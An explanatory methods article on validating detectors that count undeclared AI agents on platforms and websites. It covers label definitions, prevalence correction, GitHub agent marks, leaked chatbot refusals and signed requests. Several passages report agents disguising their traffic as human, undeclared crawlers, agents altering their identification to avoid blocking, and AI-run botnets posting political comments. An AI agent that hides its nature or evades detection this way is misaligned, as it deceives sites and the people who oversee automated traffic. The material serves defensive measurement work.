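# Obtaining ground-truth labels of AI agents for detector validation samples

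## What a validation label must establish, and how it enters a corrected count

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses actions such as which page to open, which post to answer and what to write. Such agents now browse websites and hold accounts on social platforms, alongside people and scripted bots, which follow fixed rules without a language model. Declared agents make their status known to the site or its users, but undeclared agents do not, so researchers can't count agents just by reading profiles. They rely instead on detectors, which are classifiers that use traces such as timing, wording or network traffic to mark an account, a browsing session or a single web request as agent or not agent.

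Detectors miss some agents and flag some people as agents. Researchers can correct a count for these errors if they know how often each happens, which they can find out by running the detector on cases whose status is already established. These cases form the validation sample, and the status assigned to each is its ground-truth label. The labels are usually less certain than that name suggests. Each comes from a label source, such as an agent's own announcement or a human annotator's judgement, which can be wrong or cover only certain kinds of agent.

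Suppose a research group wants to know what share of a platform's 100,000 accounts are AI agents. These accounts are its target population, the whole set it wants to make a claim about. Its detector flags 8,600 of them, an apparent share of 8.6%. The true share could be well above or below that, depending on the detector's error rates. Before the group can measure those rates, it has to decide what the label "agent" should mean.

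### Four facts behind one label

The label "AI agent" can stand for four different facts about an account. The first is that the account is automated, meaning that software submits its posts and clicks. The second is that a language model writes the text or chooses the actions. The third is that the model does this without step-by-step human direction. The fourth is that a named party operates the account. Ordinary cases satisfy only some of these.

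| Account | Automated | Language model writes or acts | Free of step-by-step direction | Named operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot that posts a weather agency's warnings | yes | no | no model to direct | yes |
| Person who pastes chatbot text under a pseudonym | no | writes only | no | no |
| Agent whose verified owner prompts it for each post | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Agent that runs on a schedule for an anonymous owner | yes | yes | yes | no |

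On Moltbook, an account's verification as an agent does not establish that an agent wrote its posts. The platform, a forum modeled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026 to AI agents only. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) treats all 46,872 accounts whose posts it collected as agents. It relies on the platform's own verification, in which an owner claims an agent through a Twitter/X account. That claim identifies an operator, but not who or what wrote a given post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) relays two findings that make this gap a practical problem. The security firm Wiz found roughly 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and the news outlet 404 Media found that the platform's exposed backend let people post directly as any agent.

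Li also traces about a third of an early collection of comments (131,399 of 405,707) to four accounts. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds, which looks like one operator's script working down a list. The comments varied a good deal, and Li suspects they were generated from different prompts. If so, a language model wrote the comments and a script chose where and when to post them, so the four accounts count as AI agents only on a loose reading of the definition.

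Autonomy, the absence of step-by-step direction, is harder to label than the rest. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that no outside observer can establish it for a single post, because the observer sees only the post, and the agent's owner could have privately told it to write the same thing at the same hour and in the same style. They make an exception for an agent that responds to a public event faster than a person could compose and send an instruction. Such a response was probably the agent's own, though a slow response is no evidence either way. They also point out that direction comes in degrees, from a vague instruction to be helpful to dictation of the exact text.

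Li is more hopeful about labeling accounts, though not individual posts. Agents built on OpenClaw, the open-source framework that Moltbook uses, wake on a schedule, at intervals of four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at regular intervals, while repeated prompting by its owner should make the intervals irregular. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, this rule classifies 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, and leaves the rest undecided.

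To count AI agents in the sense defined above, labels must establish that software operates the account and that a language model chooses what the software does. They do not need to settle autonomy or ownership. Evidence about text alone is not enough. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. That figure cannot be converted into a number of agents, because a person may have pasted in the text on any of those pages.

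### From flagged accounts to a corrected share

Two rates describe a detector's errors. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of true agents that the detector flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of true non-agents that it leaves unflagged. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023) stress for medical tests, in *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors*, that the two rates condition on different true states. A validation sample therefore has to contain both agents and non-agents.

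Suppose agents run 10,000 of the platform's 100,000 accounts and, for simplicity, people run the rest. The detector has a sensitivity of 0.59 and a specificity of 0.97.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 5,900 | 4,100 | 10,000 |
| Humans | 2,700 | 87,300 | 90,000 |
| All accounts | 8,600 | 91,400 | 100,000 |

The correction comes from medicine. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and supplied the adjustment that now bears their names. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few lines. Flags come from agents whom the detector catches and from non-agents whom it flags by mistake, so

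apparent share = Se × true share + (1 − Sp) × (1 − true share).

Multiplying out and collecting the terms that contain the true share gives

apparent share = true share × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp).

It remains to move (1 − Sp) to the other side and divide:

corrected share = (apparent share + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

For the platform, this is (0.086 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.59 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.056 / 0.56 = 10%. The numerator subtracts the 3% of accounts that the detector would flag if the platform had no agents. The denominator is the difference between the flagging rates among agents (59%) and humans (3%).

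The apparent share of 8.6% is close to the true 10% only because the detector's two errors partly cancel. It misses 4,100 agents and wrongly flags 2,700 people. The errors would cancel exactly at a true share of about 6.8%. If agents were 1% of accounts, the same detector would flag 3.6% of accounts, and if they were 30%, it would flag 19.8%. A small correction therefore doesn't show that a detector is good. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a survey of security flaws in add-on skills for AI agents, the classifier flagged 26.1% of skills, and the correction moved this only to 26.5% because the errors nearly cancelled, although the classifier had missed 11 of the 63 vulnerable skills in the validation set.

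The formula also fails when Se equals 1 − Sp, because the denominator is zero. The detector then flags agents and non-agents at the same rate, so its flags carry no information about the share. Ge and colleagues add that the apparent share should lie between 1 − Sp and Se, here between 3% and 59%. Outside that range the formula returns a share below zero or above one, which is usually set to zero or one, and this biases the estimate. In Ge and colleagues' simulations with a true share of 10% and samples of ten cases, the estimates averaged 11.4%, because the negative results that would have balanced the high ones had been raised to zero.

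When agents are rare, the count falls to that lower limit. If only 100 of the 100,000 accounts were agents, the detector would flag 59 of them along with 2,997 people, and even a small error in the estimated specificity would change the corrected count by more than the number of agents. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looks for mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports, has the same problem, with about one case in a thousand reports. It applies the correction only to reports selected by a first filter, most of which are genuine cases. An apparent share of exactly zero is worse. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of AI agents' conversations in which an automated judge flagged nothing, so reweighting the flags could not recover the number of faults.

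The same work presents its rough corrections only as orders of magnitude, because they combine a sensitivity measured over patterns of failure with a flagging rate measured over single turns of conversation. Mixing units can also make a count of agents wrong. A sensitivity measured on posts should not be used in a formula for accounts, because a detector has more chances to catch an agent when it examines twenty posts than when it examines one.

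Labels enter all this through Se and Sp and nowhere else. Suppose the group obtains 200 known agents, of which the detector flags 118, and 400 known humans, of whom it leaves 388 unflagged. These give the rates of 0.59 and 0.97. They are estimates, though, and Edwards and colleagues show how their uncertainty passes into the result. Write A for the apparent share among n accounts, C for the corrected share, m for the number of known agents and r for the number of known non-agents. Then

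variance of C = [A(1 − A)/n + Se(1 − Se)C²/m + Sp(1 − Sp)(1 − C)²/r] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

The standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so the group can conclude only that agents make up between 7% and 13% of accounts. About four-fifths of the estimate's variance comes from the sample of 400 known humans and only about 1% from the 100,000 scanned accounts, so scanning a million more accounts would barely narrow that range.

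Many studies have labels for only one class. Examples of writing without AI are easy to find, because text from before ChatGPT is almost certainly human. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) uses old essays to check how often detectors flag human writing as AI, but reports that it cannot estimate how often they miss AI use, because it has no applicants whose AI use is known. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimates its false-positive rate from scientific papers from 2020 to 2022 and assumes that the detectors miss nothing. On the example platform, that assumption would set Se to 1 and give an estimate of 5.8% instead of 10%. Old accounts would be less useful for agent counts than old essays are for text detection, because an account from 2019 may belong to a scripted bot.

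Checking flagged accounts does not show how many agents the detector missed. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) reports that manual inspection confirmed 94% of 200 flagged "puppet" accounts, which are coordinated fakes on a platform for agents. This figure is the precision, the share of flags that are right. Multiplying precision by the number of flags gives the number of agents the detector caught (5,900 in the example) but leaves out the 4,100 it missed. The researchers had no labelled set for estimating the misses, and they rightly call their count of puppets a lower bound.

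### Three tests for a label source

Before putting sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) into the correction formula, a researcher should check whether the labels are correct, whether the labelled cases resemble the target population, and whether the labels were made without using the detector or its signals. A source of labels can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

A validation label must be correct about the fact under study. An owner's claim on Moltbook may correctly show who operates an account but be a poor label of whether a model wrote its posts. Li's timing rule is a poor source of labels for autonomy, whatever its use as a detector. Li acknowledges having no posts of known origin to check it against. Li expected promotional language and owner profiles to be associated with human involvement, but neither was associated with timing. Li takes this to mean that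 each signal captures a different dimension of human influence. It could equally mean that one or more of the signals fails to capture human influence.

Li's main evidence is a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to authenticate their agents again. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours, and Li explains that human-operated agents came back first. Elsewhere in the same paper Li explains a rise in regular accounts over the days after the restart by saying that scheduled agents needed no reconfiguration and resumed before the human operators did. Both explanations cannot hold, and an event that would have confirmed the rule either way confirms little. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) gives a further reason for caution. Two timing methods, applied to one sample of Moltbook agents, marked 8.8% as possibly human-controlled and 20.1% as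 human-influenced. (Human annotators make errors of their own, which the section on annotation takes up.)

The labeled agents must also resemble the agents being counted, because even perfectly correct labels can describe the wrong agents. Epidemiologists call this problem spectrum bias. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) gives the standard example of researchers who validate an antibody test on hospital patients. They learn how well the test detects severe infections, but most infected people had mild ones. Declared agents may be similarly unrepresentative of undeclared agents, and a later section works out how that affects the corrected share. Error rates do vary between kinds of case. Visokay and colleagues tested Binoculars, a detector of machine-written text, on a multilingual benchmark and found a sensitivity of only 0.151 outside English, so they used it on English pages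 only.

The third test, independence, guards against circularity. If a group labels accounts as agents when they post at regular intervals, and its detector also relies on regular intervals, the measured sensitivity will be high but will show only that the labels and the detector agree about which accounts post regularly. For a similar reason, Visokay and colleagues do not count the commercial detector Pangram 4 as a separate reading alongside the open version of Pangram, since the two make closely related errors.

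A check on a label may not be independent of it, even when it is described that way. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted Moltbook agents into groups by signals such as verified email, owner linkage and karma (a reputation score). They kept these signals separate from the posting behaviour they wanted to compare, which is sound. They then checked the grouping against outcomes that they say played no part in it, and found that the higher group received 1.6 times the upvotes. But on Reddit, whose karma they cite as the analogue, karma comes largely from upvotes. If Moltbook computes karma the same way, the check partly repeats the grouping.

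### Labelled cases from inside and outside the target population

How closely labelled cases resemble the population under study depends largely on where they come from. Ackerman, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Regression calibration for time-to-event outcomes*, distinguish internal validation, in which researchers establish the truth for some members of that population, from external validation, in which the cases come from elsewhere. For the example platform, internal validation would mean drawing accounts from the 100,000 and finding out what each one is. Using agents that the group launches on a test site, or cases from a published benchmark, would be external validation.

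Either way, the correction assumes that the error rates in the labelled cases also hold in the target population, which statisticians call transportability. The proportion of agents can differ between the two. *Regularized Bayesian transfer learning for population-level etiological distributions*, a paper on estimating causes of death, explicitly requires the error rates given the true cause to match but allows the frequencies of the causes to differ. A validation sample with one agent for every two humans can therefore be used for a platform where agents are one in ten.

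*Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction* (Ackerman, Siddique and Stuart, 2020) shows when the assumption fails. The paper's setting is a clinical trial with a continuous outcome, but the reasoning applies here too. The assumption fails when some feature affects the size of the error and is more common in one set of cases than in the other. In the paper's simplest model, the bias is the feature's effect on the error multiplied by the difference in how common the feature is, so there is no bias if either is zero. Labelled agents can therefore differ from the platform's agents in many ways that don't affect detection without causing bias. But if they differ in posting schedule, and the detector uses posting schedules, the error rates will not carry over.

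Edwards, Cole and colleagues (2023) found that validation data drawn as a simple random sample from the target population give estimates with little bias, even when error rates vary between kinds of case. Each kind appears in the sample about as often as it does in the population, so the average error rates come out right even if nobody knows what the kinds are. Ackerman, Gan and colleagues warn that this does not extend to internal cases chosen for convenience. Accounts chosen because they were easy to label are a convenience sample, even if they all come from the right platform.

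Even good external data can leave a corrected estimate imprecise. In the worked example of Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women in an East African survey (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate study had checked a rapid test against a laboratory assay and found a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969. Correcting the count with these rates gives a prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The specificity estimate is based on 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive. If a second had tested positive, the corrected prevalence would have been below zero.

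That study had a laboratory assay, but no such test can settle whether an account is an AI agent, so researchers have to use whatever evidence they can gather. Visokay and colleagues combine both kinds of validation for web text. They estimate false-positive rates from web crawls from before 2022, when almost no page could have contained AI text, and sensitivity from four outside benchmarks. Their model lets error rates differ by language and change after the early period, so a rate from 2021 need not still hold in 2026.

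For agents, the two kinds of validation are hard to achieve together. An outside researcher may be able to draw 1,000 accounts at random from the example platform, about 100 of which will be agents, but has no sure way to tell which ones. The researcher can instead launch 100 agents and know that every one is an agent, but not whether they behave like the agents other people run.

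## Agents that declare themselves or give themselves away

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by using agents that already operate on the platform and whose status anyone can see. Some carry a declaration, such as a bot flag on a profile. Others are exposed by an operator's mistake, as when an account posts a chatbot's refusal as a comment. Both kinds are easy to collect and belong to the target population. But they are convenience samples, and a declaration can be false.

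### What each form of declaration asserts

On Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, an owner can tick a box to declare that an account is automated. X offers owners a similar label, which also names the operator's account. Neither label shows whether a language model is involved, so a weather bot and an AI agent can carry the same one.

Lists of self-identified bots have the same weakness. The dataset botwiki-2019 contains about 700 Twitter accounts from Botwiki, a volunteer catalogue of online bots. Its labels are probably correct, since few people would submit an account they run by hand. But the accounts predate ChatGPT, so testing a detector on them measures only how well it catches the scripted bots of 2019.

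Even for scripted bots, detection results depend heavily on who compiled the list. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) examined datasets commonly used for Twitter bot detection. In one popular dataset, a single yes/no question separated bots from people with 98% accuracy, but one of the questions that worked this well only picked up how the dataset's creators had gathered the accounts. Among bots of the same type, simple rules could identify which dataset a bot came from. Detectors trained on some datasets did poorly on others. A detector's sensitivity on Botwiki's accounts may therefore hold for few other bots.

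Agents that declare themselves to websites usually do so in the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser or other program sends with each request to name itself. Whoever writes the software chooses the text, so a site cannot tell from the string alone whether the name is true. Developers can make an agent's identity checkable by publishing the internet addresses their agents connect from, or by signing requests (covered in the next section).

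| Declaration | Who makes it | What it asserts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot flag on a profile | Account owner | Software posts from the account | Whether a language model is involved |
| Entry in a list of bots | Usually the bot's creator | The account was automated when listed | Whether a language model is involved |
| User-agent string | Whoever writes or configures the software | A named program sent the request | Whether the name is true |
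| Agent's bot account on GitHub | Agent's developer | The agent submitted the change | How closely a person directed it |
| Credit line in a code change | The tool by default, or a programmer | A named agent contributed | How much of the change it wrote |
| AI-content label | The person who posts, or the platform | AI made or altered the material | Who or what runs the account |

The last row needs care because platforms have begun to enforce labels of this kind. Engadget's *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content* describes Facebook and Instagram rules that require a label on images, video and audio that someone could mistake for real recordings. Meta won't recommend unlabelled posts to people who don't follow the account, and may restrict accounts that repeatedly fail to label. Facebook is also renaming its "AI creator" designation "AI-generated Page",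 to mark AI-generated personas. Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers whose accounts lack a clear label (Bell, 2026, *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account*).

These labels concern what the audience sees. A page needs the label even if a person generates the model's face, writes the captions and publishes every picture by hand. The rule on realistic media does not apply to an agent that only argues with strangers in text comments. A researcher who treated labelled pages as known agents would include the hand-run persona and miss the arguing agent. Some photo-editing tools also trigger Meta's warnings, so the content label can appear on an ordinary photograph.

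### Coding agents on GitHub

GitHub, where programmers store and share code, has hundreds of thousands of cases of agents declaring themselves. Programmers, and now coding agents, save each change there as a commit and often propose a set of commits to a project as a pull request. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), Copilot and Devin have their own bot accounts, but a pull request by Codex, Cursor or Claude Code appears under the name of the developer who started the agent. To find these agents, researchers look for other marks, such as a line at the end of a commit message, called a trailer, that reads "Co-Authored-By: Claude".

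*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) used such marks to build AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by these five agents. The pull requests came from searching GitHub for the names of bot accounts, branch names that begin with "copilot/", and trailers. The dataset has since grown to 932,791 pull requests, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). In a subset from popular projects, Codex accounts for 21,799 of 33,596 pull requests and Claude Code for 459.

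Programmers use Claude Code more than counts of its pull requests would indicate. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched commits instead, across more than 180 million repositories (a repository holds one project's code and its history). They found 850,157 commits by Claude Code and 843 by Codex. Claude Code commits directly under a signature, while Codex's work usually enters a project through a merge that squashes several commits into one and erases the credit. Searching AIDev's pull requests missed 79% of the repositories in which commits revealed Claude Code.

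The choice of mark matters just as much for a single agent. Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 commits by searching for Claude Code's bot account alone, or 3.3% of those they found by account and message text together. In the same data snapshot, a search for the phrase "Generated by Replit" matched four commits. Adding another line that Replit, a coding service, routinely inserts raised the count to 312,705. Researchers who draw a validation sample from one mark will mostly get agents that happen to leave it.

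Khosravani and Mockus checked 495 cases by hand to see how often the marks are right. Bot accounts were correct in all 92 cases from each of two snapshots. Signatures in commit messages were correct in 75% of cases in the earlier snapshot and 90.5% in the later one. Tags in author names did slightly worse in the later snapshot, partly because some human programmers are called Claude. Of 146 correct signatures, seven belonged to commits that a person had written and an agent had only co-authored, so those seven are good labels for agent involvement but not for agent authorship. A trailer also labels only one commit. The account usually belongs to a person, so a study that counts accounts should not count it as an agent.

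A missing mark is much weaker evidence. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways a mark can disappear. Claude Code lets users replace its credit line with any text, and Cursor lets them turn it off. In Visual Studio Code, a widely used editor, the default for crediting Copilot changed in three consecutive releases, so a jump in marked commits may reflect a new setting rather than more use. The paper also cites a check of 6,618 AIDev pull requests labelled as human, which found explicit agent identifiers in 5.0% of them. That check could only find agents that had left an identifier.

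Researchers also can't always settle an unmarked case by looking closely. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The project's maintainer closed it as likely AI-generated, but the contributor insisted that AI had only completed lines of code as they typed, and nothing in the record showed who was right.

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, come closest to estimating unmarked use. They searched 12,794 recent projects for marked commits or pull requests and for configuration files that hold standing instructions for an agent. Some developers exclude these files from the public copy, but the instruction to exclude them is itself public and reveals that an agent was set up. Of the 7,680 projects with a configuration file or an instruction to exclude one, 5,624 (73%)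 also had marked commits. The other 27% were set up for an agent but showed no marked work by one. Some of these may never have used the agent, so 27% is not quite a rate of concealment. The 73% may also include projects with many unmarked agent commits, because a single marked commit is enough to put a project in that group.

They then extend this result to projects without agent files. Marked commits revealed agents in 1,510 of those. If marks reveal only 73% of users there too, the real number is about 2,060 (1,510 / 0.73), and the share of all new projects that use agents rises from 72% to 76%. For older projects, the same calculation raises the share from 26% to 33%. The weak step is assuming that developers who leave no configuration files mark their commits as often as those who do. A developer who wants to hide an agent will probably remove both traces, so even the higher figures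 may be too low.

Researchers can still use marked commits to validate a detector, as long as they remove the marks first. Otherwise the detector may learn to recognise the line that supplied the label. Horikawa and colleagues paired Copilot's commits with human commits of similar size from the same project. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random agent commit above a random human one (0.5 is chance). A detector based on word frequencies reached an AUC of 0.907 when trailers and Copilot's stock phrases remained in the text, and 0.737 without them.

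They also tested detectors on an agent missing from the training data. A detector that relied mostly on message length and size of change caught 46% of Claude Code's commits when trained on examples of them. Without such examples, it caught 0.5% of a somewhat different set of test commits. All these commits were declared, so the experiment compares different products and does not show how declared agents differ from undeclared ones. But undeclared agents will include products for which researchers know no mark, and sensitivity measured on familiar agents may be a very poor guide to sensitivity on those products.

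### How few agents declare themselves

Declarations seem to be rarer outside software development, although the available figures are weaker evidence than they appear. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as it stood on 31 December 2025. For 21 agents, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default, to users or third parties, that they are AI. Seven publish stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges, so websites can recognise them. Six explicitly use strings like those of the Chrome browser and connect from home or local IP addresses, so their traffic resembles a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests.

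Staufer and colleagues write of the 21 agents that most do not disclose their AI nature. That goes further than their evidence, because they read documents without testing what the agents do, and they code "none found" separately from "none". An agent with no documented policy may still announce itself. An agent may also fail to identify itself despite a documented policy. Perplexity publishes user-agent strings, but the internet company Cloudflare reported that Perplexity also ran undeclared crawlers with generic strings.

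The Index counts products, so 21 of 30 does not mean that 70% of agent sessions are undeclared. One popular product could account for more sessions than all the others combined. The 13 business platforms in the Index generally leave disclosure to the companies that deploy the agents, so the same product may be declared on one company's website and undeclared on another's.

Arkose Labs, which sells software for detecting and controlling agents, claims in its quarterly report that personal AI agents identify themselves less than 3% of the time. Help Net Security's *Arkose Labs expands Agent Trust Manager to govern agent sessions*, which reports the figure, is a product announcement and gives no sample, method or definition of a personal agent.

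To calculate such a share, Arkose must first identify the agents that don't declare themselves, presumably with its own detector, so the detector's errors affect the result. Suppose the detector flags 1,000 sessions and 30 of them declare themselves, which gives 3%. If 400 of the others were really people, the share among the agents would be 30 out of 600, or 5%. If the detector also missed many undeclared agents, the share would fall again. Arkose's chief executive says that agents are changing how they identify themselves to avoid being blocked. If so, they probably declare themselves less often on sites that block agents, which is the kind of site likely to buy Arkose's product. Researchers should not use this vendor's estimate of 3% to scale up a count of declared agents.

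Both figures suggest that declarations come mainly from compliant operators, who gain from being recognized or lose little by it. These include companies with a reputation to protect, hobbyists proud of their bots and programmers who leave a default setting unchanged. Operators have good reason not to declare agents that would be blocked or that need to pass for human. The declared group can also change when the rules do, even if the agents themselves stay the same, because a penalty like Meta's encourages disclosure and a site that blocks declared agents discourages it.

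### Leaked phrases and refusals

An operator who wants to hide an agent can still expose it by accident. In the simplest setup, a script sends a request to a language model and posts the reply from an account. If the model refuses the request and the script doesn't check the reply, the account publicly posts the refusal.

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found a botnet on Twitter by searching for "as an AI language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used at the time when declining requests. Most of the accounts that had posted it seemed to belong to people quoting or sharing ChatGPT's answers. Some of the others promoted the same few websites, including fox8.news, which gave the fox8 botnet its name. From such clues they identified 1,140 accounts, which they then checked by hand. The accounts replied to and retweeted one another, and many used stolen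 photographs.

Detectors of machine-written text could not reliably separate the fox8 accounts from human ones. The labels are independent of such detectors because they came from a slip that gave the accounts away and from shared links.

A similar slip seems to have happened in Italy in November 2026. Sky TG24's *Bot contro politici italiani sui social* (2026) reported on comments under posts by Matteo Salvini, deputy prime minister and leader of the Lega party, and by politicians from two other parties. One comment read, in translation, "I cannot write a message aimed at insulting a specific political party." Another was a refusal to persuade particular members of the European Parliament to support a bill. The natural explanation is that a network of automated accounts had asked a model for political comments and published its refusals by mistake.

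Later reports did not confirm the cause. Some commentators blamed recent faults in Microsoft's services. Alessandro Orlowski, a cybersecurity expert, told Sky TG24 that this link was weak unless the operators had used Microsoft 365 to organise their prompts. He thought it more likely that an AI company had retired an old, permissive model and that the operators' requests had gone to a newer one with stricter safeguards. His explanation fits the evidence better, since a fault is more likely to produce error messages or silence than a reasoned refusal. But it is still a guess, because he had no access to the operators' systems.

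Other basic facts were unclear. Notizie.it's *Bot e IA nel dibattito politico* put the number of comments in the dozens and noted that nobody knew who ran the accounts. A Lega senator blamed Italian opponents, an accusation the outlet called unverified. The Swiss site cash.ch also reported that those responsible were unknown. TASR's *Pod príspevkami talianskych politikov sa objavili podozrivé komentáre*, a Slovak agency report of 15 November, placed the comments on Instagram and said they were written in English, although Italian outlets quoted them in Italian. Before using these accounts as labelled agents, a researcher would need the original comments, with their times and account names.

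A genuine leak shows that a model wrote the text and that, in all likelihood, nobody read it before it was posted. The label also requires the model to have chosen which politician to answer and when, which a leak doesn't show. A script may have made those choices, as with the four prolific Moltbook accounts in the previous section.

A sample built from leaks over-represents careless operators, because a simple filter for phrases such as "I cannot write" would have blocked many of these comments. It also over-represents operators who ask for content that a model sometimes refuses to write, such as insults. A network that asks for cheerful product reviews will hardly ever leak, and an operator can avoid leaked refusals altogether by running a model without such safeguards. If Orlowski is right, the Italian accounts could have posted unnoticed for months and become visible only when an AI company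 replaced a model, so a sudden rise in leaks need not mean a rise in agents.

Operators who forget to filter refusals probably neglect other precautions too, such as varying their posting times, so a detector may catch their agents more easily than those of careful operators. Declared agents may also be easy to catch, because they have no need to imitate people. Combining both groups would give a larger validation sample, but it would still contain few agents whose operators are trying to hide them and know how to do it.

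### False declarations and jokes

A program can send the user-agent string of a well-known agent to get into a site that admits that agent (the section on honeypots reports how often web bots misstate their identity). A programmer can type a trailer by hand, and a person can tick a bot box for fun. People have also posed as agents on Moltbook.

Leaked phrases are especially easy to imitate. People quote a chatbot's refusal when complaining about it, or post a fake one to mock an opponent for sounding like a machine. Most of the matches in the fox8 search seemed to come from people. News coverage of a story like the Italian one is also likely to prompt more jokes.

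Suppose the group studying the example platform collects its 200 known agents by searching for refusals, but 50 of them are people making jokes. The detector flags 59% of the 150 agents and 3% of the 50 people, or 90 accounts in total. Its measured sensitivity is then 0.45 instead of 0.59, and the corrected share rises from 10% to 0.056 / 0.42, or 13.3%. Agents that are unusually easy to detect have the opposite effect, making measured sensitivity too high and the corrected share too low. The two errors could offset each other, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

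Researchers can remove many of the jokes by reading each refusal in context. A refusal in quotation marks, or with a laughing comment beside it, probably comes from a person. Several different refusals from one account, posted under unrelated messages before any news coverage, are much harder to explain as a joke. Researchers should not sort the doubtful cases by a signal that their detector also uses, because the labels would no longer be independent of the detector.

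## Signed identities and challenges that test for a language model

Two newer kinds of evidence are harder to fake than a user-agent string or a credit line. An operator can sign its agent's requests with a secret key that impostors don't have, or a site can set its visitors a task that language models solve easily and simple scripts usually fail. Neither shows that a model chooses what the software does, because a signature is only evidence that the sender holds the key, and a solved task is only evidence that a language model was used to solve it.

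### How a site checks a signed request

The main scheme for signing requests is Web Bot Auth. It relies on a pair of matching keys. The operator keeps the private key secret and uses it to produce signatures, and anyone can check those signatures with the public key. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the procedure, which builds on RFC 9421, a published specification for signing parts of a web request:

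1. The operator publishes its public key in a directory, usually a small file at a fixed address on its own website.
2. The agent signs selected parts of each request with the private key. The signature must cover at least the name of the site and the address of the directory. It comes with the time of signing, an expiry time (preferably within 24 hours) and a fingerprint that identifies the key.
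3. The site reads the directory's address from the request, fetches the keys listed there and picks the one that matches the fingerprint. It can keep a copy for later requests.
4. The site checks the signature with that key. The check fails if a different key produced the signature or if any covered part of the request has changed.

The site now has a verified web address for the agent, but not necessarily the name of whoever runs it. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a card on which operators can state their identity, purpose and expected request rate. A registry can list the addresses of many directories. Because operators supply these details themselves, the link between a key and a named company is only as reliable as the checks made by whoever runs the registry.

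Web Bot Auth is still a draft. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026), a proposal for letting websites set terms for automated visitors, reports that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, adopted the draft on 1 September 2026. The working group's first version expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new one replaces it.

There is little independent evidence of how widely agents sign their requests. In the 2025 documentation that Staufer and colleagues reviewed, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Meunier and Major write that most web requests carry no signature, but they give no figure. Neither source reports what share of agent traffic is signed, so a researcher can't use them to judge how much of that traffic a signed sample leaves out.

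### What a valid signature establishes

A valid signature proves that someone who controls a key published at the stated address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major stress that it doesn't show who operates the agent or whether the request is authorised. The signature also doesn't show that a language model is involved. Their definition of an agent includes curl, a simple program that downloads the content at an address the user gives it. A scripted bot or a browser that a person controls by hand can sign requests as correctly as an AI agent can.

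A signed request may not come from the signer. If the signature covers only the site's name, anyone who captures the request can reuse the signature on that site until it expires, even for a different page or with different content. This is a particular problem for labelling posts because a post's text normally travels in the body of the request, which the signature protects only if the operator adds a fingerprint of the content and signs that too. Without a signed fingerprint, the signature is better evidence about the visit than about what the visitor wrote.

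Signatures also don't identify individual agents. One key directory can cover every session of a product with a million users, and an operator can abandon one address and set up another. Counting verified addresses therefore doesn't give the number of agents or operators.

Meunier and Major point out that an unsigned request doesn't show whether the sender is a person or a machine. Signed requests can also go unlabelled if a site can't fetch the key. If an operator's key directory goes down, many sites at once may be unable to verify any of that operator's requests, and a sample collected that day could be missing an entire product. Researchers should therefore record failed fetches separately from signatures that failed the check.

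### Verified bots and signed agents

Many websites leave these checks to Cloudflare, which handles their traffic and maintains two lists of automated visitors it recognises. In *The age of agents*, Cloudflare's August 2025 announcement of signed agents, Lee separates the lists mainly by who directs the software.

A verified bot works for its operator. OpenAI's GPTBot, for example, collects web pages for OpenAI. Cloudflare vets these bots and accepts several proofs of identity, including Web Bot Auth. A signed agent generally works for an end user, who might ask it to book a flight. Its requests must carry Web Bot Auth signatures, and it must comply with Cloudflare's policy. Operators apply through a form and choose which list to join.

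The first four signed agents were ChatGPT agent, Goose (an open-source agent from the company Block), Browserbase and Anchor Browser. The last two provide browsers on remote servers, and their customers decide what controls those browsers. None of Lee's conditions for a signed agent mentions a language model. A customer could run a fixed script through a signed browser, and it would still appear to websites as a signed agent.

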